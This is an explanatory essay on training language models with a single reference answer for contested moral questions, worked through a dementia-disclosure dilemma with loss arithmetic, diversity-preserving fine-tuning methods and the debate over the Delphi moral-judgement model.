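# Training a language model on one reference answer when a moral question has several acceptable answers

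## Reference answers and contested moral questions

After a large language model has learned to predict text from a vast body of writing, developers usually train it further on examples of how it should respond. Each example pairs a question with one written answer, which researchers call the reference answer, ground truth or gold answer, and the training pushes the model towards reproducing it. This causes no trouble when the question is about the capital of France, but contested moral questions are harder because informed and reasonable people still disagree about them after reflection. Researchers disagree about whether any single text can be the right target for such a question and, if none can, what should replace it.

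### From probabilities to a written target

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example the words so far are "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A random draw with those odds picks the next word. Say it picks "all". The program adds "all" to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which "the" now has 0.77. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the longer phrase: "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, carried on to the last word, gives a probability to any complete answer, whether or not the model ever produces it. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

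Pretraining on web text initially sets these probabilities. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model asked for the capital of France might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect pairs of a question and a reference answer, then adjust the model's internal numbers so that each reference answer becomes more probable after its question. Only the words of the answer count towards the training penalty (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), so the people who supply the answers have a large influence on what the model learns.

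SFT needs a written reference answer because its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Other training methods don't need one. Lambert contrasts SFT, which shows a model a specific response, with training on human preferences, which shows it what a better response looks like. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes between learning from expert-written demonstrations and learning from rewards for the model's own output.

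"Expert-written" is now a loose description of reference answers. According to Lambert, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. A language model may therefore have written the reference answer to a moral question, perhaps without any person reviewing it.

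### The daughter's question

A man with dementia asks every day where his wife is. She is dead. His daughter asks a language model whether she may tell him "at the shops". Three answers are defensible:

- **A:** tell him gently that she has died.
- **B:** tell him the kind untruth.
- **C:** redirect him without lying, for instance by asking him about her.

Suppose that 50 percent of a reference population, the people whose judgements define the target, favour A, 30 percent favour B and 20 percent favour C. The figures are invented, but people do disagree about this case. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, calls a very similar story "the ubiquitous case" because it is so common in arguments for lying.

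Hughes has met no exact instance of the story in 25 years of practice and doubts that it is typical. One patient came close. She had lost her husband and her son, and each time she heard of their deaths she was as upset as if she were hearing for the first time. The people around her kept to the truth. She was grateful, it became easier over time, and eventually she recalled both deaths unprompted, sad but not overwhelmed, which supports A. But for much the same situation, in which the person asks often and grieves severely, the Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* recommends acknowledging the person's feelings and moving on to something enjoyable, which is C. The charity considers it cruel to break the news repeatedly, and it accepts a direct lie only when anything else would do significant harm. People who have the same facts can therefore still disagree about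 the answer, although having more facts does narrow the disagreement.

Practice varies too. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* (Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 508 care managers in Japan, who draw up care plans and whom families often consult after a death. About 83 percent favoured telling a person with dementia that a spouse had died. Of those in favour who had faced the situation, about 44 percent had seen disclosure in half of their cases or fewer. This shows that a person's stated view and actual conduct can support different training targets. The survey's figures can't be used for the split between A, B and C, because the respondents came from conferences and workshops and the survey covered disclosing a death, not answering the same question daily.

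People can disagree even about whether B ("at the shops") is a lie. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) reports on an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity. Its panel placed responses on a scale from whole-truth telling, through looking for alternative meaning, distracting, and going along with, to lying. A sits at the truthful end and C is distraction. The panel reserved "lie" for blatant untruths that a carer initiates, so B might count as going along with the man, because it replies to his own question. But B is plainly a lie under the definition that Hughes takes from the philosopher Sissela Bok, which covers any stated message that is intentionally deceptive. The label matters to people. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying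 with intent to deceive, but a "white lie" was acceptable if the carer knew the person and meant to spare them distress.

Whether an answer is acceptable, then, depends on whose standard is used. The Alzheimer's Society's advice allows all three answers, with B as a last resort. The inquiry panel would have the daughter start as close to the whole truth as she can and move away from it only if it causes unnecessary distress. A strict opponent of lying would reject B altogether.

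### Wording, reasons and verdict

A single reference answer is harmless when the acceptable answers differ only in wording. "Tell him softly that she died" and "let him know, as kindly as you can, that she has passed away" give the daughter the same advice, even though a model assigns them different probabilities. She loses nothing important if a developer picks one of them as the reference, and every SFT example involves a choice of this kind.

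Answers can also recommend the same action for different reasons. One adviser tells the daughter to choose A, telling him, on Kant's view, which *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* summarises as a ban on lies and deception under any circumstance. Another recommends A because of its likely effects, perhaps thinking of a case from Hughes in which a man grew agitated and then violent while his sons insisted that staff say nothing of their mother's death, and became calmer once a member of staff told him. The two advisers could disagree if the daughter next asks about a case like one Kirtley and Williamson describe, in which a carer persuades someone to wash by announcing a friend's visit, knowing that no friend is coming. Kirtley and Williamson's panel would permit this if the person lacked the capacity to decide, going unwashed threatened considerable harm and the alternatives had failed.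 The adviser who reasons from effects could agree with the panel, but the Kantian could not. The reasons in a reference answer may therefore matter well beyond the question they answer, depending on how far the model applies them to new cases.

A, B and C differ in their verdicts, the part of an answer that says what to do. If the developer makes A the reference answer, half of the reference population would have advised the daughter differently. If the developer chooses C, four fifths would have, and rewording the answer would not change that. The dispute over single reference answers is about differences in verdict. Differences in reasons are a less settled case, between differences in wording and differences in verdict.

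Some training schemes separate the levels. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, has a model write out its reasoning on a dilemma and keeps for training only the outputs whose final answer matches a ground-truth label of yes, no or ambiguous. This fixes the verdict but leaves the wording and the reasons to the model. It also makes the phrasing of the question important. If the question is only whether the daughter may say "at the shops", supporters of A and of C both answer no, and a split of 50, 30 and 20 becomes 70 to 30. The label "ambiguous" would show that people disagree, but not how many hold each view or what each group would have her do instead.

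### One text per question, one viewpoint per dataset

A dataset with one reference answer per question can contain several viewpoints. A developer could write 1,000 versions of the daughter's question, replacing the father with a mother, the house with a care home, or the wife with a brother, and collect one answer to each. If one writer who believes in A writes every answer, all 1,000 will advise A. If a randomly chosen member of the reference population answers each version instead, about 500 answers will advise A, 300 B and 200 C. Conversely, a developer could commission ten answers to every question and find that they all advise A in different words.

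| | One viewpoint in the dataset | Several viewpoints in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **One text per question** | All 1,000 answers advise A | About 500 advise A, 300 B and 200 C |
| **Several texts per question** | Ten wordings of A for each question | A, B and C for each question |

The difference matters because SFT's cross-entropy loss encourages the model to give each answer in proportion to its frequency when a question appears many times in the training data with various answers, as Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*. They add that overfitting and telltale features of the text can complicate this. The 1,000 versions are also similar rather than identical questions, so the effect depends on the model treating them alike.

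Much of the argument about single reference answers confuses having one answer per question with having little variety across the dataset. The complaint that a single text excludes everyone who favours B or C is sound when every answer in the dataset advises A, but much weaker when 1,000 single texts come from 1,000 different people. Similarly, SFT's need for a text for each question doesn't justify taking every text from one writer, or from one model with consistent tendencies.

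Researchers can test a trained model's viewpoint directly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives models abstract choices about cultural values and tells them to assume no nationality, identity or biography and to answer from the perspective they would normally take. In one format the models choose between two options, and in another they explain their view in a few sentences. Other prompts give a model a principle and tell it to follow that principle even if it would otherwise prefer something else. This tests steerability, the ability to answer from a stated perspective on request. Both tests measure the combined effect of all of a model's training, so neither could show whether a particular reference answer was responsible for the result.

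### Covering views, following a view, matching a population

Rejecting a single viewpoint doesn't settle what a model should do with several. Sorensen and colleagues first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. In the invented figures, none of the three answers is correct. A and B are reasonable, and so is C if 20 percent counts as significant, though Sorensen and colleagues give no cut-off. They call the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political scientists' term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. They then distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

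Under *Overton pluralism*, the model covers the range of acceptable answers, so the daughter receives a single multi-view answer that sets out A, B and C. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model follows whatever perspective the user states. If the daughter explains that her father prized honesty above everything and asks for advice in that spirit, she gets A, argued in terms of honesty. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer about as often as a given population would, so if 100 daughters asked the question, about 50 would get A, 30 would get B and 20 would get C.

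These aims can conflict. A model that gives all 100 daughters the same survey of three options covers the views but does not match the reference population, whose members each picked one option. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each aim also has a weakness. A badly drawn window produces false balance. Steering requires somebody to decide which perspectives a user may request, and broad group labels invite stereotypes. A model that matches a population repeats its harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

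In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate this last problem, whose judgements define success, from the question of what a model should do with disagreement. They illustrate the three aims with a hypothetical city divided 50, 30 and 20 per cent over car-free streets. In the daughter's case, a developer could keep the aim of matching a population but change the population, for example from British families to Japanese care managers, and the target shares would probably change.

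The three aims also require different training data. A multi-view answer is a single text, so SFT can use it as the one reference answer to a question. Steerability requires questions that state a perspective, each paired with an answer that fits it. Matching a population requires several answers per question, or many similar questions whose answers vary as the population's do.

There are four positions on the right training target. The first is that developers should pick the most defensible verdict and train on it, which is roughly the approach of Delphi, a research model that returns a moral judgement on any situation a user describes. The second is that they should keep a single reference answer but include several defensible views in it. The third is that they should replace the single answer with a distributional target, which states how often the model should give each answer. The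 fourth is that they should drop the reference text and train on either preference data, which records which of two answers a person or a model judged better, or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring the model's answers.

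## What the training loss does with a single reference answer

SFT can be used for three of the four positions. What it can achieve for each depends on how the cross-entropy loss changes a model's probabilities, including those of acceptable answers that never appear in the training data.

### The loss and its gradient

For a question x and a reference answer y, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x)

Because the answer's probability, p(y | x), is a product of token probabilities, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

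L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had a probability of 0.77 after it. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.82 and 0.26, in units called nats, so the loss for the phrase is 1.08 nats. The loss reaches zero only when every token of the reference has a probability of 1.

To see what happens to the other answers, suppose that the model can give the daughter only A, B or C, and that it holds a score z for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For A, it is e^(z_A) divided by the sum of e^(z_A), e^(z_B) and e^(z_C). If A is the reference answer, the loss is therefore

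L = −z_A + log(e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C))

The derivative of the loss is p_A − 1 with respect to A's score, p_B with respect to B's and p_C with respect to C's. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so A's score rises by the step size times (1 − p_A), and every other score falls by the step size times that answer's own probability. The change to B's score is the same whether or not B is acceptable.

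Let the model start at the population's shares, and take steps of size 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in score at the first step | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Probability after one step | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Probability after ten steps | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The third row comes from multiplying each starting probability by e raised to its change in score, which gives 0.82, 0.22 and 0.16, and dividing each result by their total. B loses more probability than C because it started with more, so training takes the most probability from the most likely alternative to the reference answer.

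In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the same gradient for single tokens. In their example, training on the sentence "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea", although "tea" would fit just as well. In *Rethinking Structured Generation*, Rahman and Pokharel (2026) prove the equivalent result for complete outputs such as database queries. When several outputs are valid but the training data contain only one, each training step lowers the scores of the other valid outputs.

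The three-answer model leaves out the fact that real answers share tokens. Training on "Tell him gently that she died" also makes the opening "Tell him" more likely, which on its own raises the probability of "Tell him she's at the shops". The two answers first differ at the third word, where training makes "gently" more likely and "she's" less likely. How much B's overall probability falls therefore depends partly on how much of its wording it shares with A.

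### One fixed text or a fresh draw

Li and colleagues point out that if A is the reference answer every time the question comes up, cross-entropy keeps adjusting the scores to raise A's probability until it reaches 1. In practice, the steps shrink as the probability rises, and developers end training before it reaches 1.

The result is different if each reference answer comes from a randomly chosen member of the reference population. Half of the draws are A and raise A's score by 0.50, while the other half are B or C and lower it by 0.50, so on average A's score doesn't change. B's score rises by 0.70 in 30 percent of draws and falls by 0.30 in the other 70 percent, so its average change is also zero, as is C's. In general, the expected change in an answer's score is its share of the population minus its current probability, so training pushes the model towards the population's shares and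 then, apart from random jitter, keeps it there. The expected loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the population and the model, and that divergence is zero only when the two match.

The expected loss also penalizes too much certainty. If the daughter's adviser comes from the reference population, a model that gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each has an expected loss of −0.5 log 0.98 − 0.5 log 0.01, or about 2.31 nats. The model that matches the population has an expected loss of about 1.03, and even a model that gives each answer a third does much better than the confident one, at 1.10. But if every reference answer in the dataset is A, the ranking reverses. The confident model then has a loss of 0.02 and the matching model 0.69, so a developer who watches only the training loss will see the falling probabilities of B and C as progress.

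Text-generation researchers knew about this one-to-many problem well before anyone fine-tuned chatbots on moral questions. Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a reference translation that ends in "decline", where "drop" or "decrease" would work as well. Conversation allows a far wider range of good replies. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) defines the ideal objective as the KL divergence between the real distribution of replies and the model's, and explains that nobody can compute it because there are too many valid replies and their true probabilities are unknown. A contested moral question is easier in one respect, because a survey can estimate how many people favour each verdict, though not how they would word it.

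A model does learn from disagreement in its training data. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of a German sentence that appears twice in a training set, translated once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". A model that put nearly all its probability on "begin" would have a very small loss on the first example and a very large loss on the second, so training leads it to split its probability between the two words.

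Adding references doesn't always help. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as writing peer reviews, where one paper can receive several valid and overlapping reviews. Training on the separate reviews often gave worse results than no fine-tuning at all. They attribute this to targets that vary widely and don't line up with one another. Merging all the reviews of a paper into a single target that kept every distinct point worked better across three model families. This favours a multi-view answer over separate answers when the references complement each other, as reviews usually do. It's weaker evidence for the daughter's question, because A and B are rival instructions and she can't follow both.

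### Repeated passes, small samples and similar questions

The argument for fresh draws assumes an endless supply, but real SFT datasets are finite, and developers often train on them more than once. Suppose a developer has the 1,000 versions of the daughter's question, each with one answer from a randomly chosen person. During the first pass, or epoch, every example is a fresh draw. In the second, version 17 has the same answer as before, say B. A large model can learn each pairing separately. If it does, the training loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain of A on some versions and of B or C on others. It may then be just as certain on a new version, and its verdict may depend on which of the 1,000 the new version resembles.

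How soon this sets in varies. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found a brief early stage in which SFT removes noise from a model, after which overfitting dominates. If a developer wants the model's answers to match the population's shares, this is a reason to make one pass through many answers rather than several passes through a few.

Small samples cause a separate problem. With ten randomly drawn answers, there is about an 11 percent chance that none of them is C, in which case the best fit to those ten gives C zero probability. With 1,000 answers, the share of A will usually be within about three percentage points of 50 percent. Li and colleagues argue that cross-entropy matches a distribution well only when data are plentiful, as in pretraining, and that it typically does worse in SFT, where data are more limited.

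Whether 1,000 versions count as 1,000 draws or as 1,000 separate questions depends on how training on one question changes the answers to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses an equation for this from a 2024 analysis by Ren and Sutherland. For a small step, the change in the model's log-probabilities on the second question is approximately the step size multiplied by three factors:

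- the push on the scores at the first question, which is the gradient derived above;
- a kernel, which measures how closely the model's parameters tie the two questions together;
- a conversion from changed scores to changed log-probabilities at the second question.

The equation applies directly only to the first token of an answer, since every later token also depends on the tokens before it. But if the kernel is near zero for two versions of the daughter's question, training on one barely affects the other, and each version's one reference answer acts like a fixed text. If the kernel is large, the model combines the reference answers and can learn how common each answer is in the population, even though no question has more than one reference answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) presents this step-by-step analysis as a complement to studies of where training would end. It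 suits SFT, which usually stops far short of that point.

Pooling also has drawbacks. The same kernel that lets a model combine many people's answers also lets it extend one writer's preference for A to cases the writer never considered. Pooling can also average over differences that matter. If people favour A for a father who takes the news calmly and C for one who grieves anew each time he hears it, a model that treats the two cases alike will learn a blend of A and C that suits neither father.

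### Losses that keep the single reference answer

Several methods change the loss instead of the data. The oldest is label smoothing, which takes a small share of the target probability, ε, from the reference answer and divides it equally among all K options, including the reference. With ε at 0.1 and three answers, the target becomes 0.933 for the reference answer, A, and 0.033 each for B and C. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding a KL divergence penalty for straying from the uniform distribution.

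Label smoothing does address a real fault in instruction tuning, which is SFT on requests and responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this tuning substantially worsened calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found growing overconfidence in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Smoothing helped preserve calibration in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it helped much less in some settings, a difference they link to the size of a model's vocabulary and internal layers.

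Smoothing is a crude tool for the daughter's question. It erases the difference between B's 30 percent and C's 20 percent. Developers also apply it to tokens, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an ε of 0.1, each token's equal share is less than one part in a million, whether the token begins a sensible alternative or is gibberish.

Li and colleagues propose a method called Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM). In its simplest form, GEM takes score only from the model's current top answer at each step, and it stops once the reference answer is on top. If A is the reference in the daughter's case, nothing changes, because A is already the top answer. If C is the reference, score moves from A to C until the two are equal at about 0.34 each, and B ends up with 0.32. Ordinary cross-entropy would continue until A and B were close to zero.

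The full version subtracts from every answer's score in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so unlikely answers lose less than under cross-entropy. A setting called β controls the sharpening. With β at 0.7, as in the main experiments, one step towards A gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.20 and 0.15, compared with 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14 before.

The differences add up over a training run. After three epochs on an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues measured an entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are) of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. The quality of single chat answers was about the same. Li and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of adding a reward for entropy to the cross-entropy loss, but the model began to insert nonsense tokens. The reward is strongest for the least likely tokens, most of which are bad choices.

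Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy on a rescaled version of the model's probabilities. With one fixed reference text, the optimum is therefore still to put all the probability on that text. GEM preserves the alternatives in practice because fine-tuning ends before the model reaches that optimum. When the references are drawn from a population, GEM doesn't recover the population's shares either, because its optimum is flatter than the data. With β at 0.7, shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent become about 45, 31 and 24 percent.

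*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages variety only at some tokens, because others, such as the digits in a calculation, have no sensible alternative. The method acts only where the combined probability of the model's top two or three tokens falls below a threshold, which means that the model spreads its probability over several continuations. There it adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the loss, where p is the probability of the reference token. At the weight that Chen and colleagues use, the penalty weakens the push towards p = 1 but does not hold p near one half. The combined loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 0.27 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 1, so certainty about the reference token still gives the lowest loss.

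The experiments with this method covered only mathematics. On one set of competition problems, the overlap in wording between a model's solutions fell from 43.12 to 35.57 on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy straight after SFT was slightly lower than with cross-entropy, but after a further stage of reinforcement learning it was 1.20 points higher on one model and 2.06 on the other. GEM, which encourages variety everywhere, ended up less accurate than cross-entropy on both models.

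Klypa and Cherednichenko, who proposed the Tempered Focal loss (TOFU), attribute the drop in variety to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the SFT data. TOFU uses GEM's gradient to address the forgetting, and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks as the reference becomes more probable to address the neglect of rare patterns. With their settings, the weight is about 1.13 for a reference at 0.20, 0.39 for one at 0.50 and 0.004 for one at 0.90, where training almost stops. If a developer draws the daughter's answers from the population, an example of C therefore counts for nearly three times as much as an example of A. This protects the minority view, but it also keeps the model from converging to the population's shares.

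Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six models for one epoch with each loss. The table gives some of their results after training on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Overlap is the similarity in wording between ten answers to the same short prompt, from 0 to 100. Another model scored quality from 0 to 5. The last two columns give the share of malicious requests that two models with built-in safety training complied with.

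| Loss | Overlap, Mistral-12B | Quality, Mistral-12B | Harmful replies, Qwen-3-8B | Harmful replies, Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 | 54.4% | 49.3% |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 | 56.8% | 52.4% |

Before SFT, Mistral-12B had an overlap of 12.7 and a quality of 3.8, so TOFU kept most of the original variety with a small loss of quality. But overlap measures wording, and a model could score well by advising A in ten different ways. A second benchmark, NoveltyBench, is more relevant because it uses a classifier to count how many of ten answers differ in meaning. On it, Mistral-12B averaged 6.6 with cross-entropy, 8.0 with GEM and 8.2 with TOFU. None of the variety benchmarks consisted of moral questions.

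### Whether the probability goes to acceptable answers

All of these methods use the same information as ordinary SFT: the question, one reference answer and the model's existing probabilities. They keep the model from becoming too sure of A, but where the remaining probability goes depends on the base model, except in label smoothing, which ignores differences between the alternatives. According to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, a 2019 study of classifiers, smoothing encourages a model to treat every incorrect class as equally probable.

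A fourth answer to the daughter's question, D, is to tell the man that his wife has left him, a cruel lie that the Alzheimer's Society, the inquiry panel and a strict opponent of lying would all presumably reject. The base model might give A a probability of 0.45, B 0.25, C 0.10 and D 0.20, perhaps because D is common in fiction. Training on A lowers D's score faster than C's because D is more probable, but in the simplified model D only approaches C and never falls below it, however long training continues. The same is true of GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU, because they change how strongly training lowers the alternatives without adding any information about which ones are good, so a method that protects C also protects D.

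The safety results in the table fit this objection. GEM raised the share of harmful replies by more than seven points on both models. TOFU raised it by 2.4 and 3.1 points. On a second test, HarmBench, TOFU lowered the share for Qwen-3-8B and raised it for Phi-4-14B. Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU doesn't make the safer models more vulnerable, which is fair because the changes are small and mixed. But some of the preserved variety was harmful even when the right response was to refuse a malicious request, which is a much clearer case than choosing between C and D.

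One reply is that a base model's probabilities are often a good guide. Li and Lu built a translation loss on that assumption. When a well-trained model's top guess differs from the reference, they treat the guess as a likely synonym and train on it too, with a weight that grows to one half. Their models improved in most settings. The assumption is reasonable in translation, where the training data contain many renderings of the same word and most are correct. It's riskier for moral advice, because an answer can be common in web text and still be bad advice. The other reply is that the scores in a real network are not independent, so training on a gentle, truthful answer may also raise the scores of other gentle answers, including C, and lower the score of D. That is plausible, but it would depend on how the model generalises, and the altered losses don't ensure it.

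A loss can distinguish C from D if it is given a list of the valid answers. Rahman and Pokharel use the negative logarithm of the total probability of all valid answers. With A, B and C on the list, one step raises their scores by about 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03 and lowers D's by 0.20. In their experiments, this loss improved accuracy over a single reference by 1.8 points on a chart benchmark and 1.5 points on a database-query benchmark. However, the loss does not depend on how the valid answers share the probability, so a model that always advises A reaches the minimum loss.

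It also needs a reliable list of acceptable answers. For database queries, a program can run two queries and check whether they return the same result. No such check exists for the daughter's question, where the list depends on whose standard its author uses.

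## The case for one well-chosen answer

A loss that preserves variety also preserves bad answers, such as telling the man that his wife has left him (answer D). A developer can avoid this by picking one good answer and training on it until the model almost always gives it. There are four arguments for doing so.

### An acceptable answer every time

If A, B and C are all acceptable, a model that always answers the daughter with A always gives her an acceptable answer. The base model described earlier gave D a probability of 0.20, so if 100 daughters asked it, about 20 would get the cruel lie. If the developer trains on A until its probability reaches 0.98, about two in 100 would get a different answer. Matching public opinion doesn't guarantee an acceptable answer, because some people hold views that no sensible standard would accept.

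Organisations that advise the public already give one answer. The Alzheimer's Society recommends C for a situation much like the daughter's, and nobody expects it to recommend A to half of its readers.

But the argument only shows that each output is acceptable. Three developers could each train a model on a different acceptable answer, and the models would give the daughter incompatible instructions. Acceptability rules out D, but it gives the developer no reason to choose any one of A, B and C over the others. Any basis for that choice will favour some people's views over others', so the developer can't call it neutral.

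One possible rule is to pick the answer that the fewest people reject, even if another answer is more popular. The Alzheimer's Society considers A cruel if the man grieves again each time, and a strict opponent of lying rejects B. Neither objects to C, although only 20 percent of the reference population would choose it. This rule is sensible, but it favours caution over candour. Kirtley and Williamson's panel would probably have the daughter try A first.

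### Expert answers and samples of opinion

A developer could also choose an answer because it is better than the others. To be better, it only has to take account of more facts and stand up better to scrutiny. Someone who has cared for many people with dementia knows how they tend to react to such news and which ways of changing the subject fail, while a random member of the public may know neither. Calling an answer better in this sense doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks.

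An expert can also write a conditional answer, such as to tell him gently that she has died, but to stop and talk about her instead if he grieves each time as though hearing it for the first time. This is still one text with one verdict. It is arguably better advice than A, B or C alone, and it might not appear even among a thousand short opinions.

Experts disagree too, including those who have written about cases like the daughter's, so a developer who picks the expert largely picks the verdict. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often the grief eases with repetition, as it did for Hughes's patient. They also disagree about how much distress honesty is worth, and clinical experience doesn't make anyone an authority on that. Experts don't always want to give a single verdict, either. The philosophers' newspaper columns that Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected for *Towards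 Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* usually offer several perspectives.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, assembled from existing datasets. The judgements came from crowds rather than experts. For each situation, Delphi returns one short verdict and one of three labels: positive, negative or discretionary, which means the decision is up to the individual. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

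Jiang and colleagues used crowds because they thought that AI systems could not yet apply abstract principles to complex situations, and that scientists who chose the principles would be imposing their own values, since society has not agreed on any. They modelled their approach on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to put many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. One of their examples of clashing principles is lying to protect a loved one's feelings, which is close to the daughter's question.

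The 2021 paper and the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), both give Delphi's accuracy as 92.8 percent on examples outside its training data. The journal version gives 79.4 percent for GPT-3.5 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose models. For Delphi's figure, three crowdworkers judged whether each of its phrases was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is lenient for a contested moral question, because the same person may find both "it's okay" and "it's wrong" plausible.

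On the harder task of choosing among the three labels, Delphi's accuracy was 80.4 percent, rising to 93.5 percent when Jiang and colleagues counted "positive" and "discretionary" as the same label. The merged score therefore doesn't show whether Delphi can tell a good action from one that is up to the individual. The discretionary label wouldn't help the daughter much anyway, because Delphi also applies it to trivial choices such as eating apples.

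Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, warn more broadly that testing whether a model matches human judgements on curated scenarios may not measure the moral reasoning that real-world use requires.

### The dispute over Delphi's authority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argue that a judgement such as "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that produces such judgements is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting judgements are to be expected in a description of what people believe, but they are a serious problem for a system that has to turn them into one verdict, because they can't all guide the same action.

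Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's moral judgments doesn't solve this problem. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth, but only because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way. They add that the majority can be wrong: hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and many Americans once accepted justifications of slavery.

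A, B and C have no clear average. Kirtley and Williamson's panel placed distraction in the middle of its scale from truth to lying, so averaging along that scale gives something close to C, the least popular answer. Taking the most common answer instead gives A, which half the population didn't choose.

Talat and colleagues also question whose authority is behind the verdicts. Much of the source material came from Reddit, and the known annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. When a model turns their judgements into new ones, no particular person holds those new judgements or can answer for them. Users then have nobody to argue with, although Talat and colleagues consider the right to contest a moral judgement essential. Bang and colleagues raise a similar objection to Delphi's flat "No" on the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save five.

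Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports thousands of people's moral opinions without endorsing them. They say that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice, and they repeat in the 2025 version that it isn't ready to guide everyday decisions. They also argue that the judgements a moral theory starts from can conflict, as long as the finished theory is consistent. In reflective equilibrium, a standard method in moral philosophy, people begin with conflicting intuitions and revise both their intuitions and their principles until they fit together.

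The point about starting points is sound, although Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as such methods require. The comparison with a survey is less convincing, because a survey reports what share of a named population holds a view, while Delphi returns only a verdict such as "it's rude". Jiang and colleagues themselves class "people think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive, and Delphi's verdicts take the second form. The defence would work if a model told the daughter that half of the people surveyed would choose A, but the model would then be reporting opinion and no longer recommending an answer.

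Some of the criticism doesn't apply to a reference answer written by a named expert, who can defend or correct it. The examples of majority prejudice are also a reason to prefer such an answer to a poll. But A and B are still incompatible when an expert writes the reference answer, and a model trained on A never gives B, which is also a reasonable view.

### Predictability and like cases

If two sisters separately ask about their father, a model that matches the reference population has a 62 percent chance of giving them different verdicts. One sister might then tell him that his wife has died just after the other has said his wife is at the shops. A model that always gives A avoids this. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) describes treating similar cases alike as a requirement of justice. A fixed answer is also easier to check before release, and outsiders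 can notice if it changes.

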